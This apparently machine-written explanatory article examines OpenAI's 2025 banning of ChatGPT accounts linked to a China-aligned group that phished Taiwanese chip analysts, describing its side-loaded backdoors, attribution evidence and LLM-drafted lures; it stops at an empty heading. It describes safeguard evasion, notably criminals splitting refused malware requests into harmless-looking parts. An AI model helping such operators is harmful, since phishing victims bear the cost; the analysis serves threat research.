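# OpenAI's disruption of the "Phish and Scripts" hacking operation against Taiwan, 2025

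## The hacking group and Proofpoint's first findings

On 7 October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts it had banned for breaking its rules. One case, which OpenAI called "Phish and Scripts", concerned Chinese-language operators who had used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and debug their hacking tools. Their activity overlapped with that of a group that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking as UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388, respectively.

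Proofpoint, which mainly filters email for large organisations, published the first account of the group in July 2025, almost three months before OpenAI's announcement.

### Phishing, backdoors and the naming of groups

Spear phishing means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person or organisation, to trick them into opening a file or revealing a password. Ordinary phishing goes out to thousands of people at once, while a spear-phishing email may go to a single analyst at a bank and refer to the analyst's field of work.

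Opening the file often installs a backdoor, malware that lets an outsider run commands on the infected computer. Operators direct their backdoors from servers they control, and "command and control" (C2) refers to both those servers and the messages they exchange with infected machines. The infected computer usually makes the first contact because corporate firewalls tend to block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones.

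To run a backdoor without raising an alarm, the group relied on DLL side-loading, which makes a legitimate program load a malicious library file placed beside it. Windows programs keep part of their code in separate files called dynamic-link libraries (DLLs) and load them by name. Windows looks for the named file in a set order of folders, as the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft explains in *Attacking Asia with AI*, its study of the group's later attacks. If an attacker puts a malicious file with the right name in a folder that comes early in that order, Windows can load it instead of the genuine library. Because the victim started a legitimate program, monitoring software shows a legitimate program running.

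Investigators seldom see the people behind such attacks, so they work from emails, malware samples, servers and lists of targets. They group attacks that share enough of these into an activity cluster, often before anyone knows who is responsible. In *Threat Groups*, the security company Secureworks distinguishes the cluster from the people and organisations behind it, because the two need not match one to one. For example, separate groups may share infrastructure, and a subcontractor may take on a new contract.

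A hacking group can have several names because each security firm sees only part of what it does. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, compares this to a Venn diagram in which each circle holds what one researcher can see. The circles only partly overlap, so a researcher can rarely be certain that a newly found cluster of activity belongs to a group that someone else has already named. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, also cautions that different firms' definitions may overlap only in part. UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388 are probably two companies' partial views of one set of operators. Proofpoint uses the prefix "UNK_" for a cluster that its analysts have not watched for long enough to give a permanent number.

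### Why Taiwan's chip industry

Taiwan's factories make many of the advanced chips that American companies design, and Washington has increasingly restricted the sale of those chips to China. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, published on 16 July 2025, linked the spying to this pressure. Successive Chinese economic programmes, including the Five-Year Plans, have put growing emphasis on semiconductors. American and Taiwanese export controls have made it riskier for China to rely on foreign suppliers, so intelligence about the foreign industry it is trying to stop depending on has become more valuable.

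The researchers inferred the motive from the choice of targets. They wrote that espionage was "most likely" the purpose and that the activity "likely" reflected China's drive for self-sufficiency. They published no stolen documents or instructions to the operators that would confirm this.

Before March 2025, Proofpoint had directly observed only sporadic attacks on the chip sector by China-aligned groups. Between March and June, it saw campaigns by three separate clusters. UNK_FistBump posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruiters at Taiwanese chip firms. UNK_SparkyCarp sent one chip company fake login warnings to steal passwords, and UNK_DropPitch targeted people who study the industry for investors.

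The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw a smaller change. In Insurance Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Target Taiwan’s Chip Industry With Increasing Attacks* (2025), a Reuters story, a TeamT5 representative confirmed an increase in malicious email to the sector from a few hacking groups, but called it "not a wide or general phenomenon". The representative said that chips had long been a constant interest of Chinese hackers and that these groups often attacked peripheral suppliers, such as a chemical company that one of them had phished in June. Both accounts can be true, since Proofpoint filters email and learns about espionage when it reaches a customer that way. Proofpoint also noted that many established Chinese groups had moved from phishing to breaking in through internet-facing equipment, while new clusters had taken up phishing. A rise in phishing against chip firms is therefore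 well supported, but a rise in overall espionage against them is harder to establish from the same data.

### The approach to the bank analysts

In April and May 2025, UNK_DropPitch emailed individuals at several large investment firms who specialised in Taiwanese semiconductor and technology companies. Two of the firms were in Asia and one was in the United States, according to Insurance Journal. The attackers used email accounts they had created themselves and claimed to represent an investment firm that wanted to collaborate on research, but the firm did not exist. UNK_FistBump had sent its job applications from hijacked accounts at Taiwanese universities.

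Proofpoint took the targeting of investment analysts as a sign that Chinese intelligence collection extended beyond the companies that design and make chips. The researchers did not say what an analyst's computer might hold, but it could plausibly contain information on many companies' orders, capacity and suppliers that an outsider would otherwise have to steal from each company separately.

The late-April version of the attack began with a link that appeared to lead to a PDF introducing the fictitious firm. Clicking it downloaded a compressed folder containing a malicious library and a harmless program named to look like a PDF of introductory documents. An analyst who opened the supposed document started the program, which side-loaded the library. The malware then copied both files to a new folder with a random name. It also set up a scheduled task, labelled as a computer health check,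 that restarted the program every five minutes, so closing the program or rebooting the computer would not get rid of the malware.

The library contained a simple backdoor that Proofpoint named HealthKick. It contacted the operators' server, ran whatever commands came back, and returned the output. Volexity later treated HealthKick as the earliest form of GOVERSHELL, the backdoor family that the group went on to develop.

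By late May the operators had changed the payload. They still used an introductory document as the lure and side-loading for delivery, but the compressed folder was now on a commercial web-hosting service and the library contained a reverse shell. This even simpler tool makes an infected computer connect out to the operators and gives them a command prompt on it. They used it for what Proofpoint called initial enumeration and discovery, which means finding out what kind of machine they had reached and what was on it.

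When a target looked worthwhile, the operators installed Intel Endpoint Management Assistant, a legitimate product that IT departments use to control computers remotely, and configured it to report to their own server. A commercial management tool gives more control than a command prompt, and security software is less likely to flag it. Proofpoint first saw that server in April, so the group had probably planned this last stage before it wrote to most of the analysts.

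In June the campaigns reached American academics and think tanks. Proofpoint mentioned these attacks only briefly, when discussing the group's servers, and did not describe the emails or the malware. OpenAI's October list of targets also included academics and think tanks.

### How many targets, and whether any attack succeeded

News coverage of the July report often said that 15 to 20 organisations were targeted. That figure came from Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint researcher who led the work, and covers all the campaigns in the report. Kelly told The Hacker News (2025) that the organisations ranged from medium-sized businesses to large global enterprises. UNK_DropPitch targeted far fewer, and the only public count is the three investment firms that Reuters mentioned. Kelly also said that some campaigns sent one or two emails to chosen individuals, while others sent as many as 80 to a single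 company.

Proofpoint also told The Hacker News that it had notified every targeted organisation and knew of no compromise resulting from the campaigns. Reuters could not independently determine whether any attack had worked.

That statement seems to conflict with the company's own description of the reverse shell. Operators can explore a computer through a reverse shell only if the malware is already running on it, and Proofpoint wrote that they had used the shell against targets and then installed the management tool on the interesting ones. Its researchers did not explain how the two statements fit together. They may have run the malware on a decoy machine and watched the operators work there, a common practice in the industry that would explain how they could observe the operators' typing so closely. Proofpoint may also have used "compromise" to mean a confirmed break-in at a named customer,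 a stricter test than a few commands run on one computer. Or some infections may have occurred where Proofpoint could not see them. The safe reading is that the company knew of no successful break-in by mid-July, not that none had taken place.

### Signs of modest skill

Some of what Proofpoint found in the tools looks like the work of people who were in a hurry or had limited experience. HealthKick disguised its traffic as TLS, the standard encryption for web browsing, by starting its messages with the bytes that mark a genuine TLS record. It actually scrambled the messages with XOR, a simple method that combines each byte of a message with a byte of a key. The fixed key, "mysecretkey", was written into the malware, so anyone with a copy of HealthKick could read all of its traffic.

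HealthKick checked incoming messages for the fake TLS header twice, so a command worked only if the server sent the header twice. The analysts could not tell whether the developers intended this or made a mistake and then worked around it on the server.

The reverse shell had almost no error handling. When an infected machine connected, the server sent the greeting "Server ready", which the shell tried to run as a command. The server and the shell also exchanged regular "ping" signals to show that the connection was alive. The server's pings often ran together with what the operators typed, which caused errors. The operators also made typing mistakes, so Proofpoint concluded that a person was probably entering the commands by hand.

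Simplicity alone is poor evidence of low skill. Proofpoint's notes for *Phish, Chips & Voldemort*, a podcast episode about the same research, describe basic backdoors as making a "strategic comeback". A small tool is easy to replace once defenders discover it, and a group that intends to switch to commercial management software needs only a brief foothold. A deliberate choice could explain why HealthKick did so little, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a shell that tried to execute its own server's greeting as a command.

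The group's tools had these faults in April and May 2025, before OpenAI disclosed anything about the group's accounts. The faults do not show whether the operators were already using AI, because a careless programmer could have written a shell with no error handling by hand or pasted in generated code without testing it. Proofpoint made no claim about AI use by UNK_DropPitch in its July report.

### The evidence for a link to China

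Proofpoint described UNK_DropPitch as "China-aligned" and, in its summary of findings, as one of three "Chinese state-sponsored" actors. "State-sponsored" is the stronger claim, and the published technical evidence supports it less than it supports "China-aligned."

Much of that evidence links the group's servers to one another. Two of them, one used for HealthKick and one for the remote-management tool, were rented from a Russian hosting provider and had nearly identical network names that referred to Elliot Alderson, the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*. The group had used similar names in its email addresses. Proofpoint searched for the same pattern and found more servers that the group probably controlled, several of which directed malware in the June campaigns against American academics and think tanks. This is good evidence that the same operators wrote to the bank analysts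 and to the academics. Neither the Russian hosting nor the *Mr. Robot* references are evidence of the operators' nationality.

Software on the servers points more towards China, though weakly. Two of the servers found through the naming pattern ran SoftEther VPN, as did a third connected with one of the group's domains. Several Chinese espionage groups use SoftEther to manage their servers and to move data out of victims' networks, but it is free, open-source software that anyone can install.

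The most specific clue is a certificate, the credential that a server presents when it sets up an encrypted connection. One server in the *Mr. Robot* series presented a certificate that researchers had previously seen on machines controlling several custom malware families used by Chinese state-sponsored groups, most often a backdoor called SideWalk. Kaspersky had noted it in research on MoonBounce, malware that hides in a computer's firmware, and the consultancy PwC had noted it in work on TA415, a Chinese group also called APT41. Proofpoint could not explain the reuse. The certificate might come with malware that several Chinese groups share, or the groups might get their servers from a common supplier. Either explanation would place UNK_DropPitch among Chinese state-linked hackers without identifying it as a particular group.

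The certificate would also have no bearing on the group if the server belonged to someone else. Proofpoint had found that server through its name, described servers found this way as "likely" under the group's control, and left this one out of the list of UNK_DropPitch addresses at the end of its report.

Proofpoint was cautious about shared tools elsewhere in the same research. UNK_FistBump used Voldemort, a custom backdoor that Proofpoint had previously seen only TA415 use, and used it in much the same way. Proofpoint still tracked the two groups separately, because other parts of the attacks differed and because Chinese espionage groups often share custom tools. By that standard, a shared certificate is far from enough to identify an organisation, and Proofpoint did not name one. The remaining evidence is the choice of targets, which closely fits Chinese state interests, and technical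 traces that are consistent with a Chinese group but don't rule out others.

The Chinese government has responded only in general terms. After the July report, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Reuters that cyberattacks threaten every country, including China, and that China "firmly opposes and combats all forms of cyberattacks and cyber crime", as Insurance Journal reported. In October, CNN asked the embassy about OpenAI's findings. The spokesperson Liu Pengyu replied, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China", and described China's policies for governing AI, according to Lyngaas and Sciutto in *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*. CNN's story dealt mainly with a different part of OpenAI's report, on surveillance. Neither embassy statement addressed UNK_DropPitch or the evidence about its servers.

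## Volexity's evidence of automated phishing

From June 2025, the American security company Volexity detected spear-phishing emails from the same operators to several of its customers in North America, Asia and Europe. It published its findings in *APT Meets GPT* on 8 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable and patient hacking group, usually one that works for a state. Volexity concluded that UTA0388 was using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

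Volexity inferred the use of AI from the contents of the emails and malware, especially the mistakes in them, whereas OpenAI could see what its users had typed.

### Invented researchers and longer conversations

The operators posed as senior researchers and analysts at organisations that sounded real but did not exist. OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025), a threat-database entry named after Volexity's report, reports dozens of campaigns over three months. As the group widened its targeting, it wrote in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

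Most of the first emails contained a link to a compressed folder on a commercial cloud service. In one email that CyCraft reproduced, the link was behind a picture that looked like an attached PDF. The folder held a legitimate program, named after a subject the target worked on, and a hidden library containing GOVERSHELL. Opening the program side-loaded the library, as in the attacks on the bank analysts.

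In later campaigns the operators turned to rapport-building phishing, starting with harmless emails and sending the link only after the target replied. A polite question about someone's research contains nothing malicious for an email filter to detect, and a person who has already exchanged several emails with a supposed colleague is more likely to open a file. The delay also hides the group's download sites from people who never reply.

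Such conversations take time and language skills, and an LLM reduces the need for both. Google Threat Intelligence Group later described hacking groups that used AI to streamline this kind of phishing. But in January 2023, when ChatGPT was less than two months old, Insurance Journal (2023) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about two groups that already used the technique. Cold River, a Russian group, built rapport with its targets before sending a malicious link, and Charming Kitten, an Iranian group, used the same methods. Rapport-building by itself is therefore no sign of AI.

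The pace of the emails is also weak evidence of automation on its own. UTA0388 sent up to 26 phishing emails within three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. One person could send that many, about nine a day, by hand. The pace is stronger evidence when the emails differ, because writing a new email for each target takes much longer than copying an old one.

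### Five versions of GOVERSHELL

Volexity counted five versions of the group's backdoor, starting with the HealthKick malware that Proofpoint had found. The Hacker News listed when each first appeared, and CyCraft described how each communicated with the operators.

| Version | First seen | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| HealthKick | April 2025 | Ran commands through the basic Windows command prompt and disguised its messages as encrypted web traffic |
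| TE32 | June 2025 | Gave the operators a live connection to PowerShell, a more powerful Windows command tool, and protected messages with AES, a strong standard cipher |
| TE64 | Early July 2025 | Asked the server for instructions through ordinary web requests and could report details of the infected computer |
| WebSocket | Mid-July 2025 | Used a web connection that stays open in both directions and took tasks from a queue; included an "update" command that did nothing |
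| Beacon | September 2025 | Returned to separate web requests, at intervals that the operators could set and randomise |

Some of these changes were improvements. AES is far harder to break than HealthKick's scrambling with a fixed key, and irregular intervals make an infected machine harder to spot in network records. CyCraft also found that GOVERSHELL contacted no server the first time it ran. It set up a scheduled task and closed, and the task later restarted it with settings that turned on communication. An automated security system that ran the file only once would therefore detect no suspicious traffic.

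The way UTA0388 changed its code between versions may be a sign of AI use. A programmer who wants a new feature usually adds it to the existing code, because that code already works and a rewrite brings new bugs. UTA0388 repeatedly replaced the code that handled communication and switched programming languages from C++ to Go. Hive Systems' *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT for Malware and Phishing Campaigns*, a security vendor's summary of the case, calls this "non-iterative rewriting". A chatbot asked for a program in a new conversation may produce code that barely resembles its previous answer, and starting again takes almost no effort. TecnetOne, another vendor that restated Volexity's findings, also attributed the differences to different prompts.

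Malware developers had reasons to rewrite their tools long before chatbots existed. Antivirus software recognises known code, so new code can escape it. A group with several programmers may also produce versions that have little in common. Publicity is a less convincing explanation here, since TE32 and TE64 both appeared before Proofpoint described HealthKick on 16 July. The operators might still have replaced their malware because they noticed it was failing.

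A more recent case makes it more plausible that UTA0388 used AI, but doesn't prove it. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware collection. Bitdefender described seven families of remote-access tools. Uren warns that if other groups do the same, analysts will find it much harder to group related attacks and identify who is behind them.

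### Mistakes in the emails

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Volexity argued that the campaign's incoherence suggested "context-unaware automation", meaning that software was producing messages without any check on whether they made sense for the recipient.

Some emails mixed English, Chinese and German. TecnetOne describes messages with a Chinese subject line and German text, which is good evidence that nobody who could read both languages checked them. An LLM may have produced the mixture, since it can switch languages when its instructions are in one and its source material is in another. But a careless employee who knew no German could also have pasted a machine translation under the wrong subject line, or a script could have filled a template from the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

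The attackers may have deliberately invented the "Copenhagen Governance Institute", which Hive Systems counts among the emails' "hallucinations", the false details that LLMs often present as fact. They needed a fictitious institution, and the same group had already made up an investment firm in the spring. Other false details are more revealing because they made the emails less convincing. TecnetOne mentions signatures that combined three unrelated names, and Truesec's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Group Leverage ChatGPT* mentions addresses and phone numbers that were obviously fake. An LLM could have made these errors, but so could a template that drew names from mismatched records, or a person who reused an old signature and forgot to delete part of it.

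The choice of recipients suggests automation more strongly than it suggests an LLM. CyCraft found that the group had gathered addresses from organisations' websites, group contacts and outdated staff accounts. It even used placeholders such as "firstname.lastname@domain", which organisations publish to show how their addresses work. A person copying addresses by hand would probably skip a placeholder, but a scraper would take it because it is a simple program that collects anything shaped like an email address. Scrapers are much older than ChatGPT, and CyCraft accepts that either an LLM or a scraping tool could explain the pattern.

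The compressed folders also contained files that the malware did not need, including pornography, recordings of Buddhist chants and meaningless text. These files are the weakest of the signs that the operators used an LLM. Truesec thought they were probably "AI slop" that the LLM had added on its own. That would require an AI system that chose the files and packed the folders itself, and Truesec gave no evidence of one. With an ordinary chatbot, the user packs the folders. The operators could have added junk to change a folder's size and digital fingerprint, which can help it get past filters, or a badly written script could have included whatever else was stored in the same place.

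Careless staff are a serious alternative explanation for several of these errors, even in a state-backed operation. *Tall Tales*, a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, raises the possibility that another China-linked phishing group was working under a specific contract for access to email accounts. A contractor paid for volume might not bother to proofread. Nobody has shown that UTA0388 worked this way, and careless contractors could also have used LLMs.

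The errors are also weaker evidence together than their number suggests, because they may share a cause. One badly configured mailing script could mix up languages, jumble signatures and send emails to placeholder addresses. But such a script would not explain how the group produced tailored messages in five languages. Human writers with translation software could have written them, but an LLM would have been quicker and cheaper.

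In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could carry out spear phishing without human help. They divided 101 participants into four groups and measured how many clicked a link in an email. Fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. Adding a human to the AI process raised the rate only to 56 per cent. The automated tool also built accurate profiles of its targets in 88 per cent of cases. Tailored phishing without supervision was therefore feasible, and the emails could be less clumsy than UTA0388's. If an LLM did write UTA0388's emails, their blunders probably came more from a poor set-up than from any general limit of the technology.

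### How confident Volexity was

Volexity had a "high degree of confidence" that UTA0388 used LLMs to assist its operations, according to a passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a newsletter by the NCSC's chief technology officer (Whitehouse, 2025). It had only "medium confidence" that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to generate and send emails with "little to no human oversight in some cases", The Hacker News reported.

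In intelligence work, medium confidence usually means that the evidence is credible but too thin to rule out other explanations. "LLM or otherwise" could include an ordinary script, and "in some cases" allows for the possibility that people read and approved the other messages. Some human involvement would also fit the rapport-building campaigns, where a nonsensical reply could lose a target who had already answered.

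Volexity concluded from the evidence as a whole that the group used LLMs, but acknowledged that no single artefact proved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's discovery of ChatGPT accounts linked to the group is much stronger evidence than odd phrasing or stray files.

Not all later summaries kept Volexity's two judgements separate. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, wrote in its *Cyber Brief 25-11* (2025) that the group was "very likely" using LLMs, which is close to Volexity's position. CyCraft wrote that the evidence "confirms" the use of ChatGPT for phishing and malware, a reasonable reading once OpenAI had reported on the accounts. But it also treated the emails' errors as a sign of "AI-generated text produced without human oversight", which presents Volexity's medium-confidence judgement as a finding and omits the possibility of a script.

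### The link to Chinese interests

Volexity's judgement that UTA0388 served the interests of the Chinese state is separate from both claims about AI. TecnetOne reports that Volexity held this judgement with high confidence, and cites the targets, the servers and traces of Simplified Chinese in the malware as grounds for it.

The targets suggested an interest in Asian geopolitics, and in Taiwan especially. That fits Beijing's priorities, as Proofpoint's list of targets did.

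TecnetOne says the servers overlapped with those of known Chinese operations. Infosecurity Magazine says more specifically that they resembled the infrastructure of UNK_DropPitch. That resemblance is a good reason to think that Volexity and Proofpoint were watching the same operators. But it strengthens the link to China only as far as Proofpoint's own evidence does, so the two companies' server evidence is not independent confirmation.

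TecnetOne says that the paths inside GOVERSHELL contained Simplified Chinese characters. Programs can retain the names of folders on the computer where someone built them, so these characters may be a clue to the developers' language. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified Chinese, and an attacker could plant such a trace to mislead investigators. An accident seems more likely than a plant because this group made many other mistakes.

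## What OpenAI found in the ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI, which could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT, described the case in five pages of its October report. It later published nearly the same text on a separate web page titled "Phishing and scripting support". That page, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), is dated 1 October, although the report came out on 7 October.

### The link between the accounts and the group

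OpenAI described three connections between the accounts and the group that Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. The activity in the accounts overlapped with what the security industry had published about the group. Some of the Go code the users were writing resembled the group's malware. And at least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had "reportedly" also sent phishing messages.

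The email address is the strongest of this evidence. Another group with the same interests might choose similar targets, and a security researcher studying GOVERSHELL might well ask ChatGPT about similar code, but neither would be likely to sign up with an address that the attackers used for phishing. However, the address connects only one account to the group, and OpenAI did not explain how it connected the others.

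OpenAI's use of the word "reportedly" suggests that it learned about the phishing from someone else. Proofpoint is one possible source, since its July report listed two addresses that UNK_DropPitch had used to deliver malware in April and May. Volexity is another. OpenAI's report links to Volexity's study under a different title and dates it 6 October, two days before the study came out, so OpenAI had probably heard about it in advance. If the two companies shared findings, the match between the accounts and the attackers is more credible, but their reports are less independent than they look.

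### The targets and the question of who gave the orders

OpenAI listed three sets of targets: Taiwan's semiconductor sector, American universities and think tanks, and organisations associated with ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Proofpoint had already seen the group target people in the first two sets, but its July report did not mention the third.

OpenAI added that people sometimes call these critics the "five poisons". Tibetan Review's *China targeting ‘Five Poisons’ that give its rulers sleepless nights* (2023), citing a British intelligence assessment, lists the five as Taiwanese independence, Tibetan independence, Xinjiang separatists, the Chinese democracy movement and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, has a broader list that includes Tibetan Buddhists and Uyghur Muslims in general,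 so it could cover a Uyghur cultural association with no interest in independence. OpenAI did not say which of the five the operators had pursued or name any organisation.

The combination of targets makes a purely criminal motive less likely. A criminal might steal chip companies' plans to sell them, but would have little use for a Tibetan exile group's correspondence. OpenAI wrote that the operators showed "hallmarks consistent with cyber operations conducted to service PRC intelligence requirements", citing the targets and the use of Chinese. OpenAI was judging whose needs the spying would meet, and did not name any ministry, military unit or company as having ordered the work.

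In *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, explained why that distinction matters. He described a Russian propaganda operation whose themes closely followed the Kremlin's priorities, but whose operators had also used ChatGPT to advertise unlicensed online gambling. That would be odd work for a government office but normal for a public relations firm with several clients. Nimmo said it was "always a mistake" to assume that a government runs an operation just because the operation serves its interests.

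Chinese hacking may involve similar arrangements. Citizen Lab suspected that another group was phishing under a contract, which would have come through Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese system that uses civilian contractors. The evidence from the ChatGPT accounts is consistent with UNK_DropPitch being either a state unit or a private company with a state customer.

### Writing the emails

The operators followed what OpenAI called a "detailed and formulaic" method. They first had ChatGPT write a short, formal and polite email from an invented academic, industry figure or conference organiser. The intended recipients included admissions offices, industry associations and suppliers. The operators then often asked ChatGPT to change the tone, use words that people in the recipient's region would use, or refer to a particular institution. They also asked for subject lines.

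The operators wanted emails in both Simplified and Traditional characters. To sound Taiwanese, an email needs local vocabulary as well as Traditional characters, because Taiwan and the mainland have different words for many ordinary things. "Software", for example, is *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan. A Taiwanese engineer might immediately become suspicious of a supposed local colleague who used mainland words.

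OpenAI also mentioned English and Japanese emails. It did not mention French or German, the other two languages in Volexity's collection. Its list may be incomplete, since it said only that the languages "included" the ones it named. But the messages that mixed German with Chinese, which contributed to Volexity's suspicion of automation, may have come from another tool.

Despite this editing, the operators left "implausible example contact details" in the signatures. The word "example" suggests that ChatGPT had filled in sample details that the user was meant to replace but didn't. Truesec had noticed obviously fake addresses and phone numbers in the emails that reached targets, and OpenAI's observation makes a chatbot a more likely source of them than a faulty mailing template. Truesec also points out that people find it much harder to recognise a false address in a country they do not know.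 An operator in China checking a European signature would have had as much trouble with this as the recipient.

The requests for changes suggest that a person edited at least some of the emails, since someone who asks for a different tone has presumably read the draft. Volexity suspected that some emails went out with little or no human oversight, and this could still be true, because a script may have sent the edited emails or written others that no one edited. OpenAI could see only the drafting done in ChatGPT.

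### Help with code

The technical requests fell into a few broad categories. Most of them also have an everyday use.

| Kind of help | What the operators wanted | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted communication | Programs that exchange scrambled messages over ordinary web connections | Developers of chat or banking apps |
| Remote commands | A way to run commands on another Windows computer and collect the results | IT departments that manage office computers |
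| Inspecting a computer | Code to list or stop running programs and identify antivirus software | Technicians tracing a fault |
| Simple concealment | Renamed functions, hidden text and less conspicuous network traffic | Companies that want to make their software harder to copy |
| Public scanning tools | Help with installing free security scanners and saving the results | Security staff checking their own networks |

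OpenAI judged the operators to be "technically competent but unsophisticated", and gave their use of AES as an example. AES scrambles a message with a secret key, and the recipient needs the same key to read it. Nobody has a practical way to break the cipher, so its protection depends on keeping the key secret. A careful developer has the two computers agree on a new key for each connection, so that a stolen key exposes only one conversation.

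The operators discussed details of AES encryption with ChatGPT and asked for code that would change keys during a session. Yet they "still used a simple static key", one that stays the same every time. A fixed key had already made HealthKick's traffic readable to anyone with a copy of the malware.

Switching from XOR to AES was still worthwhile. An analyst can often work out a short, repeated XOR key from recorded traffic alone, but has to find a copy of the malware to recover a well-chosen AES key.

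Other espionage tools have also relied on fixed secrets. MITRE ATT&CK's *Encrypted Channel*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a backdoor called HAMMERTOSS that made its key by combining a fixed value with text from that day's tweet. A fixed key alone is therefore weak evidence of low skill. It is stronger evidence here because the operators had discussed AES in some depth and still used a crude method. They may have been in a hurry or not understood the advice. They may also have kept a sample key from generated code, much as they kept the sample contact details in their emails.

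### How closely the requests matched the malware

The ChatGPT users' requests broadly resemble the later versions of GOVERSHELL. They asked for help with encrypted web requests, connections that stay open and regular check-ins with a server. They also wanted messages in JSON, a common format for structured data. According to CyCraft, one version of GOVERSHELL used JSON for its reports.

Those features are also common in legitimate software, so they are weak evidence of who wrote a particular program. But OpenAI found that "implementation details" in some of the operators' Go work overlapped with what the industry had published about GOVERSHELL or HealthKick. The phrase normally refers to the particular choices a programmer makes when building a feature, such as how to lay out a message. Two programmers are less likely to share those choices by chance than the features themselves. OpenAI did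 not publish the details, so outsiders cannot judge how distinctive they were. They probably concern the later versions, because HealthKick predates the group's switch to Go.

From this overlap, OpenAI concluded that the operators had used its models "to try to support their primary malware development". It did not claim that ChatGPT wrote any version the group deployed. The operators could have asked ChatGPT to repair existing code, or tested a feature and then abandoned it. In another case in the same report, involving Korean-language accounts, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models generated the malware used in a related campaign. It made no equivalent statement about GOVERSHELL.

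### The "gray zone" and refusals

Most of the Phish and Scripts requests fit OpenAI's description of a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text or modifying code. OpenAI used the term in its report's opening summary to describe threat activity across all its cases, and again for the Korean-language accounts, but not in its pages on Phish and Scripts.

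Refusing every request of this kind would turn away translators, programmers and network administrators, so OpenAI says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A polite conference invitation is innocuous by itself, but suspicious if the same user also asks for code that identifies antivirus software and the user's email address has already appeared in a phishing campaign. OpenAI did not disclose how it first noticed these accounts.

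A drawback of this approach is that ChatGPT keeps answering while a pattern emerges. Before OpenAI cut off their access, the Phish and Scripts operators had obtained what the company called "ready-to-send phishing emails", as well as help with their code.

OpenAI also says in the opening summary that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", a claim about the report's hacking cases as a group. The clearest example involved Russian-speaking criminals. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for keyloggers, which record what a victim types, and for exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software. The criminals asked for harmless-looking components instead, and OpenAI thinks they probably assembled the malware elsewhere.

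OpenAI's account of Phish and Scripts mentions no refusals. The operators may never have asked for anything plainly malicious, or OpenAI may have left the refusals out. The exact wording of the requests would help show how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI described some requests as being for encrypted "C2" (command-and-control) components. If the operators used that term themselves, it was a fairly strong hint about their purpose, although legitimate security testers use it too. If OpenAI added the label, the requests may have looked like routine network programming.

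### The plan to use DeepSeek

The operators also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name. OpenAI thought they were exploring a system for mass phishing. Such a system might read web pages, compile a list of people to email and write each of them a message likely to interest them. OpenAI's summary of the case refers to an "external LLM API", a connection that could let the operators' own software send requests to another company's model.

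OpenAI did not say why the operators chose DeepSeek. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the report, Derek Johnson wondered whether they were dissatisfied with the American product. He also noted that DeepSeek is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no account for the developer to monitor or close. Lower costs or easier access from China could also have been reasons.

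This plan would explain some of the oddities in Volexity's evidence. A program that collected addresses from websites and passed them to an LLM could easily have sent a carefully tailored email to a placeholder address, which a person working in a chat window would be less likely to do. But OpenAI could not confirm that the operators ever built the system, or which model they used if they did. It also did not date the research, which may have come after the emails Volexity collected.

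Investigators have run into the same limit in other cases. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one provider may see only part of it.

### The bans and the missing details

OpenAI disabled all the accounts it had linked to the activity and shared "relevant indicators" with industry partners. Indicators are traces, such as email addresses, server names or the digital fingerprints of files, that other companies can look for in their own records. OpenAI did not name the partners or describe the indicators it shared.

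Banned operators can open new accounts or move to another company's model. Nimmo described a different group, which ran a covert influence campaign. After OpenAI banned that group, its social media accounts went quiet for about ten weeks, then started posting again without OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had caught the same operation. Nimmo did not know where the group went after that.

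OpenAI called the Phish and Scripts accounts a "cluster" but did not say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the group's phishing involved ChatGPT. It also did not say when the operators used the accounts. Its announcement said the cases came "from the past quarter", which places the investigation roughly between July and September 2025. The operators could have opened their accounts much earlier, perhaps before HealthKick appeared in April.

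OpenAI did not publish the prompts or ChatGPT's replies, or say which of its models the operators had used. It had some reason to withhold the exchanges, since publishing them could help other attackers and reveal how its investigators work. It also did not identify any victims or say whether any email drafted in ChatGPT had led to a break-in.

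## How much the AI helped

Without a public list of victims, outsiders cannot measure ChatGPT's contribution by counting break-ins. They can still look for signs of uplift, which is how much an AI model adds to what attackers can do without it. A model may give them a new capability or let them do familiar work faster, in greater volume or to a higher standard.

### New capabilities

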